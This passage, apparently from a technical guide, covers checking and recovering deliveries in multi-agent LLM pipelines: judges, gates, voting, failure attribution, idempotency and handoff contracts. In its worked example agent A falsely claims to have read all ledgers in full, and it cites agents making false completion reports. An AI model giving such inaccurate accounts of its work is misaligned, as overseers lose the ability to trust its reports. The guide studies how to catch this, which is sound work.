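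The judge also needs to see all the relevant evidence. Im tried a safeguard in which a model had to approve each change to the data before it was made, but the surrounding program showed the model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, an order's status began at character 950, and the model rejected a legitimate change five times because it could not confirm the status.

### Judges that resemble the agent

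A judge may share the blind spots of the agent it judges. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh context and without being told which model wrote each answer. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The effect extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 comparisons from four older families of open-weight models. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. The order of the answers had an even larger effect, and swapping it reversed 55.4 percent of the verdicts.

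With newer models, *GAUGE* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents by about 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to GPT-5.5's scores. The ranking of the agents stayed the same, which is reassuring for someone comparing agents. However, an acceptance gate has a pass mark, and an extra 0.75 points could allow a faulty delivery to pass.

A judge from another model family is a reasonable default if it is good at the task. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a strong second model found 58 percent of factual errors, while the original model found 48 percent in a fresh context. But on code, the original model did slightly better overall because it raised fewer false alarms.

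Adding more judges can make matters worse. Suppose that each of $n$ judges accepts a particular wrong delivery with probability $p$, independently of the others. With an odd number of judges, the majority accepts it with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.3, three judges reduce the chance of a false pass to 22 percent and five reduce it to 16 percent. But if judges usually pass that kind of faulty delivery, so that $p$ is 0.7, three judges raise the chance to 78 percent and five raise it to 84 percent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns of this effect when judges share blind spots. It also reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, so a team that upgrades agent A should measure the judge's errors again.

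The judge should return a verdict without changing the product. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared reviewers that could also rewrite what they reviewed. When Codex with GPT-5.5 reviewed drafts by Claude Opus 4.7, it repaired 3 faulty drafts and broke 13 working ones. When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, it repaired 26 and broke 5.

### What to leave to people

People should decide whatever depends on preference or authority. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a compelling logo, where a person has to supply the standard of success, usually over several rounds. People should also decide when the evidence is unclear and a wrong decision would be hard to undo.

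People are not a perfect last check, however. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on bugs that human reviewers had found before a change went into the program and on bugs found only afterwards. The five most serious findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. Using both is sensible for important work, since each caught bugs that the other missed.

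Reviewers, whether people or agents, also need a written standard more specific than "check that this is all right." Im's two annotators read the same policy, but at first they agreed in only 65 percent of conversations on whether the agent had complied with it. After they settled on a common criterion, they agreed in 74 percent.

### Accepting part of a delivery

A delivery with one bad item may still contain good ones. *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026), a system that produces video games, has each agent return one of three statuses. "Done" means the orchestrator should validate the outputs and continue. "Partial" means it should keep the valid outputs, record every issue and continue only if that is safe. "Blocked" means it must wait. The orchestrator may not rewrite an agent's return, so it cannot change "partial" to "done" under pressure to make progress.

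Whether it is safe to continue depends on what the next agent needs. Let $V$ be the items that have passed their checks and $N_j$ the items that agent $j$'s precondition requires. Agent $j$ may start when

$$N_j \subseteq V$$

If the West ledger won't open, B has to wait, but an agent writing only about North and South can start. The orchestrator must keep the missing ledger on its list as an open task with an owner. Otherwise "two of three accepted" may become "accepted" in the next handoff note, and nobody will follow up on the West ledger.

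This works only if the items are independent. Suppose A used the wrong dates for South. The error may come from a misreading of the quarter that affects all three figures, so the orchestrator should check the dates of the other two before it accepts them. An action that can't be undone, such as publishing the report, should wait until the whole delivery has passed.

### Checking that parallel deliveries agree

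If the company has three hundred ledgers and several agents read them at the same time, each delivery can be correct and the combination wrong. Let $L$ be the set of ledgers and $S_i$ the ledgers that agent $i$ covered. The orchestrator first needs to confirm that

$$\bigcup_i S_i = L \quad\text{and}\quad S_i \cap S_j = \emptyset \;\text{ for } i \neq j$$

so that no ledger is missing and no two agents counted the same one. A correct total does not guarantee this. If two agents both count a ledger with sales of 40,000 euros and everybody skips a different ledger with the same sales, the sum still matches finance's figure.

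Next, a program should compare whatever the deliveries are supposed to share, such as the dates of the quarter, the exchange rate and the version of the customer list. It should compare all the deliveries together, because checking them in pairs missed every naming conflict in Heng's experiment. Ordinary code should also add up the results. *QPipe* (2026), in which agents write programs for quantum computers, combines partial results with a fixed script when the rule is a sum or an average, and uses a model only when the rule requires interpretation.

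The orchestrator also has to determine when the deliveries are final. In *VERDICT* (2026), agents verify different parts of one program at the same time, and a change by one can create work for another. An agent counts as converged only if it is idle, has completed every duty it tracks and has no messages waiting. An agent can also stop because it has used up its budget, so the work may be incomplete even when every agent has stopped.

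A correction to one part can also break another. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that each control part of a computer network. After a repair, the paper's orchestrator measures every condition in the contract again, including those that passed before. For the ledgers, a corrected exchange rate would mean recalculating every figure that used it.

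### Checking agent A's delivery

Suppose A returns the right amounts for all three regions but writes "none found" under restrictions for West. Its report ends, "All three ledgers read in full; no restrictions apply." But West's ledger does contain a restriction, in a note at the bottom, below the sales table.

| Check | What the orchestrator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Compares the delivery with the schema | Passes |
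| Completeness | Looks for three regions, each with an amount, unit, restriction, ledger version, row and lookup status | Passes |
| Reconciliation | Opens each cited row, repeats the conversion and compares the sum with finance's 9.2 million euros | Passes |
| State | Confirms that no ledger has changed and compares the report with A's tool log | A opened all three ledgers but read only the sales table in West's |
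| Model judge | Asks a model for every sentence in West's ledger that limits the use of its figures | Finds "not for publication before finance signs off" |
| Person | Asks the finance director whether the figure may appear in the report | No answer yet |

The tool log disproves A's claim to have read the ledgers in full. It doesn't establish that a restriction exists, so the orchestrator should treat the restriction as undetermined at that point. The model judge then receives the ledger without A's "none found", because seeing it might cause the judge to stop looking. Code can confirm that the sentence the judge quotes is in the ledger, which guards against an invented restriction, but the judge could still overlook a real one.

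The orchestrator can now accept all three amounts and reject West's restriction field. B needs only the amounts, so it can start its forecast, but the orchestrator must mark the forecast as restricted too. C has to wait for a corrected handoff note. If finance had announced the restriction by e-mail instead of in the ledger, the first five checks would have missed it, and only the finance director could have kept the figure out of the report.

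## How much checking pays, and where to place it

Suppose a chain has ten handoffs, and each agent that starts from correct input does its work correctly with probability 0.95. Without checks, all ten succeed with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Two runs in five therefore contain at least one error, although each agent looks reliable. Checks can lower that share, but they take time, cost money, and sometimes reject good work.

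### The arithmetic of a checked chain

We now add an acceptance gate after every agent. Each gate catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct deliveries. After a rejection the agent tries once more, and after a second rejection the run stops. We assume for now that the second attempt has the same chances as the first.

| Outcome of one step | First attempt | With one checked retry |
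|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 0.9025 × 1.0875 = 0.9815 |
| Accepted and wrong | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0100 | 0.0100 × 1.0875 = 0.0109 |
| Rejected | 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0875 | 0.0875 × 0.0875 = 0.0077 |

The factor 1.0875 counts the first attempt plus the 8.75 percent of cases that get a second. Over ten steps:

- The run is right throughout with probability $0.98147^{10} \approx 0.83$.
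- It stops somewhere with probability $1 - (1 - 0.00766)^{10} \approx 0.07$.
- It finishes with an unseen error in the remaining 10 percent of cases.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a general form of this calculation. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the check rejects an attempt, $\alpha$ the share of accepted work that is wrong, $R$ the number of attempts allowed and $T$ the number of steps. The whole chain is right with probability

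$$\left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^T$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.01/0.9125, or about 1.1 percent. More retries affect only the first factor. With unlimited retries, no run would stop, but about 10 percent of runs would still end with an unseen error. A check that caught 95 percent of errors would cut that to about 2.5 percent with a single retry.

### When one check pays

Let $p$ be the chance that the work is right, $d$ the share of errors the check detects, $f$ its false-alarm rate, $L$ the loss if an error passes, $c$ the cost of the check and $r$ the cost of redoing the work. The check pays when

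$$(1-p)\,d\,L \;>\; c + \left[\,p f + (1-p)\,d\,\right] r$$

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. The right side is the cost of the check plus the chance of a rejection times the cost of redoing the work. With the rates above, $c = 1$ and $r = 10$, the right side is 1 + 0.0875 × 10 = 1.875, so the check is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 47. For example, the check prevents an average loss of 0.04 × 100 = 4 if an error costs 100, but only 1.6 if an error costs 40.

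For a check that costs almost nothing and never raises a false alarm, the rule becomes $L > r$, so the check is worth running whenever an undetected error costs more than redoing the work. False alarms can raise the break-even loss considerably. With the same costs, it would be about 168 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's policy, a combination that rejected most of the correct conversations in Im's test, and about 37 for Im's simple rule in code.

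The inequality seems to favour any check at all when $L$ is enormous. But a weak check can't make a dangerous action safe, and the agent may also have the option of not acting. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses this case. Let $\kappa$ be the cost of not acting, $q^+$ the chance that work is wrong after passing the check, and $q^-$ the chance that it is wrong after failing. The check can improve the decision only when

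$$\frac{\kappa}{q^-} < L < \frac{\kappa}{q^+}$$

Below this band, acting is the better choice even after a failed check, and above it, acting is too risky even after a pass. With the rates above, $q^+$ is 1.1 percent and $q^-$ is 46 percent, so if holding back costs 100, the band runs from about 219 to 9,125. The cost of the check narrows the band further. If wrongly publishing West's sales would cost the company more than 9,125, this check can't change the decision, and publication has to wait for better evidence, such as the finance director's approval.

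### Retries that repeat the error

A failed attempt is a sign that the task is hard for that agent, so a second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares the published results of three coding agents with the results expected if attempts were independent.

| Agent | Solved on the first attempt | Attempts allowed | Solved at least once | Prediction if independent |
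|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | 76.1% | 3, in the same context | 81.2% | 98.6% |
| USEagent | 33.2% | 5, each starting fresh | 49.5% | 86.7% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 5, each starting fresh | 44.1% | 79.0% |

Yang blames Verdent's shortfall on failed attempts that stay in the context and mislead the next one, and recommends clearing the context before a retry. That is plausible, but the data don't establish it. The model closely matches Verdent's result because its one free parameter was chosen to do so, and the agents that started fresh fell short by even more. A shortfall can also occur because some tasks are too hard for the agent.

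By this model, each Verdent retry succeeded only 11.3 percent of the time. Suppose the same were true in the ten-step chain after a genuine error, while a retry after a false alarm still succeeded 95 percent of the time:

| Ten handoffs | Right throughout | Unseen error | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Checks, retries as good as first attempts | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| Checks, retries that seldom fix an error | 60% | 12% | 28% |

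In the last row, adding checks does not increase the number of correct runs. It only makes most of the bad runs stop where somebody can see them. This matters a lot for an investor report, but much less for a task where a stopped run is as useless as a wrong one.

The checker can repeat its own errors too. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied an automatic answer checker on eight attempts at each problem by the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The checker's errors on attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. A standard formula from survey statistics converts $n$ judgements with average correlation $\phi$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

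$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi}$$

For eight attempts, this gives 1.7. The correlation was close to zero where the checker only had to allow for formatting differences, and between 0.38 and 0.69 where it had to interpret structures such as fractions. A checker that misreads A's correct delivery may therefore also misread the second.

### Checkers that share blind spots

Adding gates of the same kind has a similar limit. Later gates add little because the errors that reach them are the ones this kind of checker misses. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates an example in which half the answers are right at first, each gate passes 30 percent of wrong answers on average, and two gates' verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3. Five independent gates would leave 0.24 percent of accepted answers wrong. With the correlation, five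 gates leave 4.7 percent wrong, about 20 times as many.

If the gates never catch a share $b$ of the errors, then no number of them can raise the share of accepted work that is right above

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$$

If the check in our chain always misses the same 20 percent of errors, reliability cannot exceed 99.0 percent per step, or about 90 percent over ten steps, even with a hundred gates at each handoff. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but measurements of real judges also show strong dependence.

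In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On the main test, their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. On two other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine agreed on the main test, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. An orchestrator can't know which judge is best without labelled answers. People also disagree about many of these questions, so a panel might do better on plainer facts.

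The pattern does appear in other studies, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, 87 percent of them on average chose the same wrong answer.

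These results undercut the more optimistic claims for voting. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design from the company Lyzr, calculates that a vote among five agents, each wrong 5 percent of the time, is wrong only about 0.1 percent of the time if their errors are independent. But if one task in a hundred misleads all five agents in the same way, the vote is wrong at least 1 percent of the time.

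### A million steps without an error

Voting can still work extremely well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs without a mistake. The puzzle involves moving a stack of discs between three pegs, and with 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. A fresh agent running on the inexpensive GPT-4.1-mini made each move, given only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, discarding any that were too long or badly formatted.

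If each answer is right with probability $p$, the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes and there are $s$ steps, the chance of a perfect run is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

For ten handoffs with $p = 0.95$ and $k = 3$, this gives a 99.85 percent chance that all ten are correct, with an average of 3.3 answers per step. The checked chain above reached only 83 percent, but it needed fewer than 1.1 attempts per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which made the method practical for a million steps.

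The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Each move has one correct answer that a program can compare exactly, whereas two sound forecasts may differ in every number. The errors were also close to independent, since no step went wrong in both of two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps. Even so, one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. In the quarterly report, voting would not have caught the missing unit in North's sales figure, because three copies of A with the same brief could all agree on 4,200 without a unit.

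### Errors that later steps correct

So far we have assumed that every error lasts to the end of the chain, which is too pessimistic. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents operating computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, and the recovery rate was 54.8 percent on desktop tasks and 32.8 percent on web tasks. *MASIF* (2026) found that, in teams of agents, the agent responsible for a local error repaired it in 20.3 percent of cases and worked around it in another 14.3 percent.

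If later steps correct a share $s$ of the errors, the loss in the rule becomes $(1-s)L$. If $s$ is one half and $L$ is 100, the check prevents an average loss of 2 and costs 1.875, so it is barely worth running. Correcting half the errors later would also make the unchecked chain right 78 percent of the time instead of 60.

However, counting on recovery at a handoff would be risky. An agent that clicks the wrong field can see the result on its screen, but B sees three numbers and has no ledger to compare them with. A fix may also come too late. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the model MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47 percent of the financial-modelling tasks where it had made any, but only 9 percent of those tasks ended correctly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 50 and 45 percent.

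Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of agent teams. The original error typically entered 18 percent of the way through a run and surfaced much later, which suggests that an early check would have errors to catch. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but agents rarely acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, and no response fully removed the false belief. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the assumption behind it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often repairs succeed, and a language model did the annotation.

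Errors can multiply as well as fade. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites error amplification factors of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for those with a central coordinator. Such factors are a shaky basis for planning because error amplification did not significantly predict team performance in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared 260 configurations.

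### Where gates belong

Checking early helps because the facts are still in a form that code can compare. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in the output of the first of four agents that turned company filings into reports. Without checks, 60.7 percent of the errors reached the final report. A check only at the end lowered that to 58.4 percent, while a gate at each of the three handoffs lowered it to 16.2 percent. The first gate caught 75.4 percent of the errors, and the other two together added only 1.5 points.

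The comparison overstates the gates' advantage. The check at the end could only detect errors, because no agent was left to correct them. The gates also had the correct values to compare with, though a company's ledgers offer the same kind of reference values. Adding the gates lowered the reports' quality score from 4.16 to 3.93 out of 5, mostly because later agents often left a gap where a gate had removed a wrong figure. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), most of the failures from which the pipelines could not recover began with a flawed plan in the first step, which is another reason to check early.

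Evidence is mixed on whether an error does more damage when it reaches more agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu et al., 2026) planted errors in teams of agents that answered questions. An error in the input shared by all agents cut accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input cut it by about 2 to 4. But *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu et al., 2025) injected faults into more than 100 workflows and found that the number of agents using a step's output had little or no effect on the damage. Faults in the final step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable.

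One possible explanation is that the number of receivers matters less than whether any of them has another source for the fact. A stronger argument for a gate before a fan-out is the amount of work that would otherwise have to be redone. If an orchestrator has the wrong dates for the quarter, correcting one line before it sends them to three hundred agents avoids having to reread three hundred ledgers afterwards.

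Elsewhere, whether a check is worthwhile often depends on its cost. Ro and colleagues found that a single check by language models could multiply the cost of a step by up to 53. For a step that costs 10, the break-even loss would then exceed 13,000. They cut the total time by up to 48.7 percent by letting the next agents start while a check was still running and discarding their work if the check failed. This is safe only while the work can still be discarded, so an irreversible action has to wait for its check.

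For the quarterly report, the gates would go in these places:

| Point in the work | Gate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before A starts | Code checks the dates and access to the ledgers | A mistake here affects every figure |
| Between A and the other two agents | Code compares each amount with its source and the sum with finance's total | The check is cheap and decisive, and both B and C depend on the result |
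| Between B and C | Code confirms that the forecast starts from the accepted total | No check can yet show whether the growth assumption is right |
| Between C's drafts | None | C can still change the wording at little cost |
| Before publication | Code searches for restricted figures, a model looks for statements that reveal them, and the finance director approves any release | Nobody can take the report back |

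## What to do when a delivery is rejected

When an acceptance gate rejects a delivery, the task is still unfinished, and other agents may already be working from the faulty version. The orchestrator should take four steps in this order:

1. **Stop dependent work.** Hold every agent whose precondition includes a rejected item, along with any irreversible action.
2. **Keep the rejected delivery and the verdict.** Save both unchanged, with the contract and the input versions. Give the next attempt its own identifier.
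3. **Find the side at fault.** This may be the sender, the receiver, an outside service or the check itself.
4. **Choose a remedy.** The options are repair, retry, reassignment, reduced scope, undoing and escalation to a person.

The saved record shows whether a second attempt repeated the first mistake or made a new one.

### Finding the side at fault

A broken contract term usually shows which side is at fault, but the orchestrator should also check its own evidence. For example, if finance's total is out of date, A's correct figures will fail reconciliation.

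Similar symptoms can have different causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) describes three ways a tool call can fail: the agent invents an argument, the outside service is down, or the service returns malformed data that the agent doesn't check. Asking the agent to try harder won't help if the service is down.

If no contract term points to the cause, an orchestrator can ask a model to read the record of the run and name the agent and step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced this task as automated failure attribution. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. In a failed run, the decisive error is the earliest one whose correction leads to success:

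$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t):\; Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0} t$$

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. GPT-4o identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time when it read the whole log at once. Its best accuracy at identifying the step was 14.2 percent, when it read the log one step at a time.

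Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The model found the right step in 50.8 percent of the short runs and 35.7 percent of the long ones. It found the right agent in 66.7 percent of the short runs and 82.1 percent of the long ones.

More complete records also help identify which agent and step caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Accuracy rose from 17 to 30 percent in identifying the faulty step and from 54 to 66 percent in identifying the faulty agent. These figures assume that the model knows the correct final answer, which an orchestrator in the middle of a task usually doesn't. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 26 percent for steps and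 59 percent for agents.

Which agent is responsible also depends on how one defines responsibility. If A omits a unit and a verifier whose job is to check units misses it, Zhang and colleagues would blame A because its error came first, while Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier because the team could still have recovered at that point. Most of the customer-service failures examined in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) had no decisive action, because the fault was something the agent failed to do.

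High benchmark scores for finding the faulty step in an agent's run can be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied a benchmark with artificially inserted errors. In one set of runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on these runs found the faulty step at least 99.7 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error.

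A better test is to correct the suspected step and see whether the task then succeeds. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this with 62 failed runs in a simulated online retailer's back office. A diagnosing model chose one step and a replacement action. The program restored the state before that step, took the new action and let the original agent continue five times. For comparison, it also replayed the original action. The corrections raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points across 13 models, and the differences between the models were not statistically significant.

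A wrong diagnosis can also make things worse. In one run, nine models corrected a faulty e-mail, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Another model instead changed a refund made just before the e-mail. All five continuations then failed, compared with two of five failing when the agent's original refund was left unchanged.

An orchestrator should treat a model's diagnosis of a failure as a hypothesis and, where possible, test it on a copy of the environment. A single diagnosis is too weak a reason to replace an agent or reduce its permissions. Patterns over many runs are more informative. In a hand-built team of five agents, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods were often wrong about individual runs but correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

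### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When to choose it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair: the same agent corrects named items | The fault is known and the rest is sound | The agent repeats its misunderstanding |
| Retry: the same agent does the task again | The cause was temporary and a repeat is harmless | The same error, or a duplicate action |
| Reassignment: another agent takes over | The agent lacks an ability or has failed repeatedly | The successor must rediscover what the first agent learned |
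| Reduced scope: deliver only what passed | The accepted part is useful alone | Someone mistakes it for the whole |
| Undoing: reverse or offset an effect | The effect is harmful and a remedy exists | The reversal fails or is incomplete |
| Escalation: a person decides | The decision needs authority, or the limits have run out | Delay |

Repair works best when the agent receives information it lacked. In Orzechowski and colleagues' test of completion contracts, some agents gave a storage site's everyday name where the service required an internal identifier. The service accepted the request but copied nothing to the site. The next attempt supplied the correct identifier, which a bare "try again" would not have done. Canale and Soulis cite another study in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance repaired only 6.9 percent of them.

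When a different agent takes over a task, the best place to resume may change. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) compared places to intervene in runs on a simulated shopping site. In one comparison, intervening at points chosen for the agent itself raised its reward by 0.17, compared with 0.10 at points chosen for another model. An orchestrator that replaces A should therefore reconsider which of A's steps the new agent needs to redo.

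### Why a restart can do harm

Rereading a ledger is harmless, but repeating a payment may charge the company twice. The difference is idempotency. An operation $f$ is idempotent if doing it again has no further effect:

$$f(f(x)) = f(x)$$

Setting a price to 500 euros is idempotent, so repeating the request does no harm, but repeating a request to add 500 euros to a bill charges the customer twice. Retrying is most dangerous after a timeout, because the payment may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived. The orchestrator should therefore check the account before it sends anything again.

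An idempotency key makes the repeat safe. It is a unique value that the client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, set out how a server should respond:

| What arrives | Response |
|---|---|
| A new key | Carry out the request |
| The same request and key, after the original finished | Return the original result |
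| The same request and key, while the original is running | Return a conflict error |
| The same key with a different request | Reject it |

Payment companies such as Stripe and PayPal already use similar keys. For agents, ordinary code should create the key before the first attempt and store it with the task. If a model writes a fresh key for each attempt, the server will treat the second payment as new. A successor needs the original key and its expiry time in the handoff note.

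### Undoing work that has taken effect

An idempotency key prevents a second payment but can't reverse the first. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes dividing a long database job into a sequence of smaller transactions. If they don't all finish, the system runs compensating transactions to offset the effects of those that did, as a refund offsets a payment.

Suppose an agent arranges a translation of the finished investor report:

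| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Book a translator | Cancel the booking | A cancellation fee |
| Pay 800 euros | Request a refund | Both payments in the accounts, and perhaps only part of the money |
| Send the report | None that makes the translator forget it | The translator knows the contents |
| Collect the translation | None needed | Nothing |

If the payment succeeds but the translator then falls ill, the agent can cancel the booking and request a refund. Once the report is sent, however, the work must go forward. arc42, a resource for software architects, calls this kind of step the pivot. Later steps should be safe to retry until they succeed. All the important checks, including the search for West's figure, therefore belong before the pivot.

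Compensation can also fail. Microsoft's guidance on compensating transactions recommends recording progress so that the system can resume from the failed step, and making each step idempotent. Without idempotence, a retry could refund the 800 euros twice. Sometimes only a person can complete the recovery.

### Continuing from where the work stands

Often the work already done is fine and only part of the task is missing. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must pay one invoice and send the receipt. The user confirms the invoice and the agent pays it, but another model takes over before the receipt is sent. Restarting the task could pay the invoice twice, while declaring success would leave the receipt unsent.

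Their method, Commitment-Frontier Residual Completion (CFRC), separates fixed progress from what the agent still owes. Fixed progress consists of choices the user has accepted and effects that trusted receipts confirm. Let $F$ be the fixed progress, $O$ the open obligations and $s$ the current state. The successor's continuation $\sigma$ must satisfy

$$\text{Exec}(\sigma; s) \wedge \text{Preserve}(\sigma; F) \wedge \text{Complete}(\sigma; O)$$

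so it must be possible to carry out from the current state, leave the fixed progress intact and complete everything still owed. CFRC works in three stages:

1. It writes a contract listing $F$ and $O$ before the successor proposes anything, then freezes it. The successor can't make an obligation disappear by forgetting it.
2. The successor plans all the remaining work, using a copy of the environment where one is available.
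3. A program checks the whole plan against the contract before allowing any change to the real environment. It accepts completion only on receipts from the real environment.

The five benchmarks were STATE-Bench, ToolSandbox, Agent-Diff, and the retail and airline parts of τ²-Bench. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini began each task and GPT-5.5 could take over. The table shows average scores and total costs across all five.

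| Arrangement | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini does everything | 58.5% | $19 |
| GPT-5.5 does everything | 69.6% | $108 |
| GPT-5.5 takes over without a contract | 58.9% | $69 |
| Takeover with a contract | 62.1% | $47 |
| Contract and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45 |
| Full CFRC | 70.8% | $39 |

Taking over without a contract cost $50 more than leaving the whole task to the small model and gained only 0.4 points. Full CFRC slightly outscored GPT-5.5 working alone, at an average of 34.6 percent of its cost on each benchmark. Of the compared methods that choose which model should handle a task or move hard tasks to a stronger one, two ran on all five benchmarks. RouteLLM-BERT scored 2.0 points below GPT-5.5 at 59.7 percent of its cost, and FrugalGPT scored 1.3 points below at 96.3 percent.

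A poor start limits what a successor can achieve. When Claude Haiku 4.5 began the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol finished them, the score was 5.0 points lower than when Sol worked alone. CFRC preserves accepted choices without checking whether they were good. For example, a receipt proves that a payment was made, but not that it went to the right supplier. After a rejection, the orchestrator must therefore first decide which progress it still accepts.

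The contract can also be incomplete. In an audit, it listed 62 of the 68 changes that the agents still had to make. Later checks blocked four of the six omissions, but the other two led to false reports of completion. If a real action fails partway, CFRC stops without undoing anything, and the next attempt needs a new contract based on the new state. The tests involved planned handoffs from a cheaper model, so they are only indirect evidence about recovery after a rejected delivery.

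### When to stop trying

Every recovery needs a limit on attempts and time. Orzechowski and colleagues allowed three cycles and 120 seconds, after which the task ended as "unverified". For the two models whose charges they recorded, the gate and its recoveries added 5 to 17 percent to the bill.

Retry limits at different levels multiply. If a tool, a subagent and an orchestrator each make up to three attempts, one faulty request can run $3^3 = 27$ times. It is safer to let one level control the retries and have the others report failures upwards.

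Agents can also pass a task in a circle, for example from A to B and back to A. The task's record should list every agent that has held it, and a program should block the task from returning to any of them unless the message adds something new, such as a correction or an answer. A cap on the number of transfers stops circles in which each message adds only a trivial detail.

When the orchestrator reaches the limit, it can either deliver the accepted items with the gaps clearly marked or escalate. An escalation should contain the decision needed, the evidence, the options, a deadline and what happens if nobody replies. If the action is irreversible, the agent should not take it without a reply.

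### Refusing and acting both have a cost

A gate that rejects everything never passes bad work, but it also never finishes a task. Its operator should therefore report two rates:

$$\text{false-pass rate} = \frac{\text{bad deliveries accepted}}{\text{all bad deliveries}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{good deliveries rejected}}{\text{all good deliveries}}$$

Deng and colleagues found that 2 of the 43 plans CFRC rejected were blocked unnecessarily. This figure doesn't measure the share of good plans that CFRC rejected, and it excludes the 81 other times CFRC held back.

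How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Canale and Soulis had five models supervise agents live, without knowing whether a run would fail. The models intervened in almost all of the 62 runs heading for failure, and in 1 to 8 of the 25 heading for success. The unnecessary interventions did little harm because the agents usually finished anyway. A false alarm that cancels a paid booking would do more harm. An operator should therefore also report how many tasks finished correctly and what harm the refusals caused.

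### Agent A's second attempt

Suppose A reports North's figure as 4,200 euros. The three amounts add up to 5,004,200 euros, but finance's total is 9.2 million. The orchestrator holds B and C, opens the ledgers and finds "thousands of euros" in North's heading. A's contract required a conversion to euros, so A is at fault and a repair is enough. If the brief had asked only for the figure in the ledger, the orchestrator would have to correct the brief.

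The orchestrator sends A this message:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Second; the first delivery and verdict are on file |
| Accepted | The entries for South and West; do not change them |
| Rejected | North's unit and amount in euros |
| Evidence | The North ledger's heading gives "thousands of euros" |
| Return | North's original figure, unit, amount in euros, ledger version and row |
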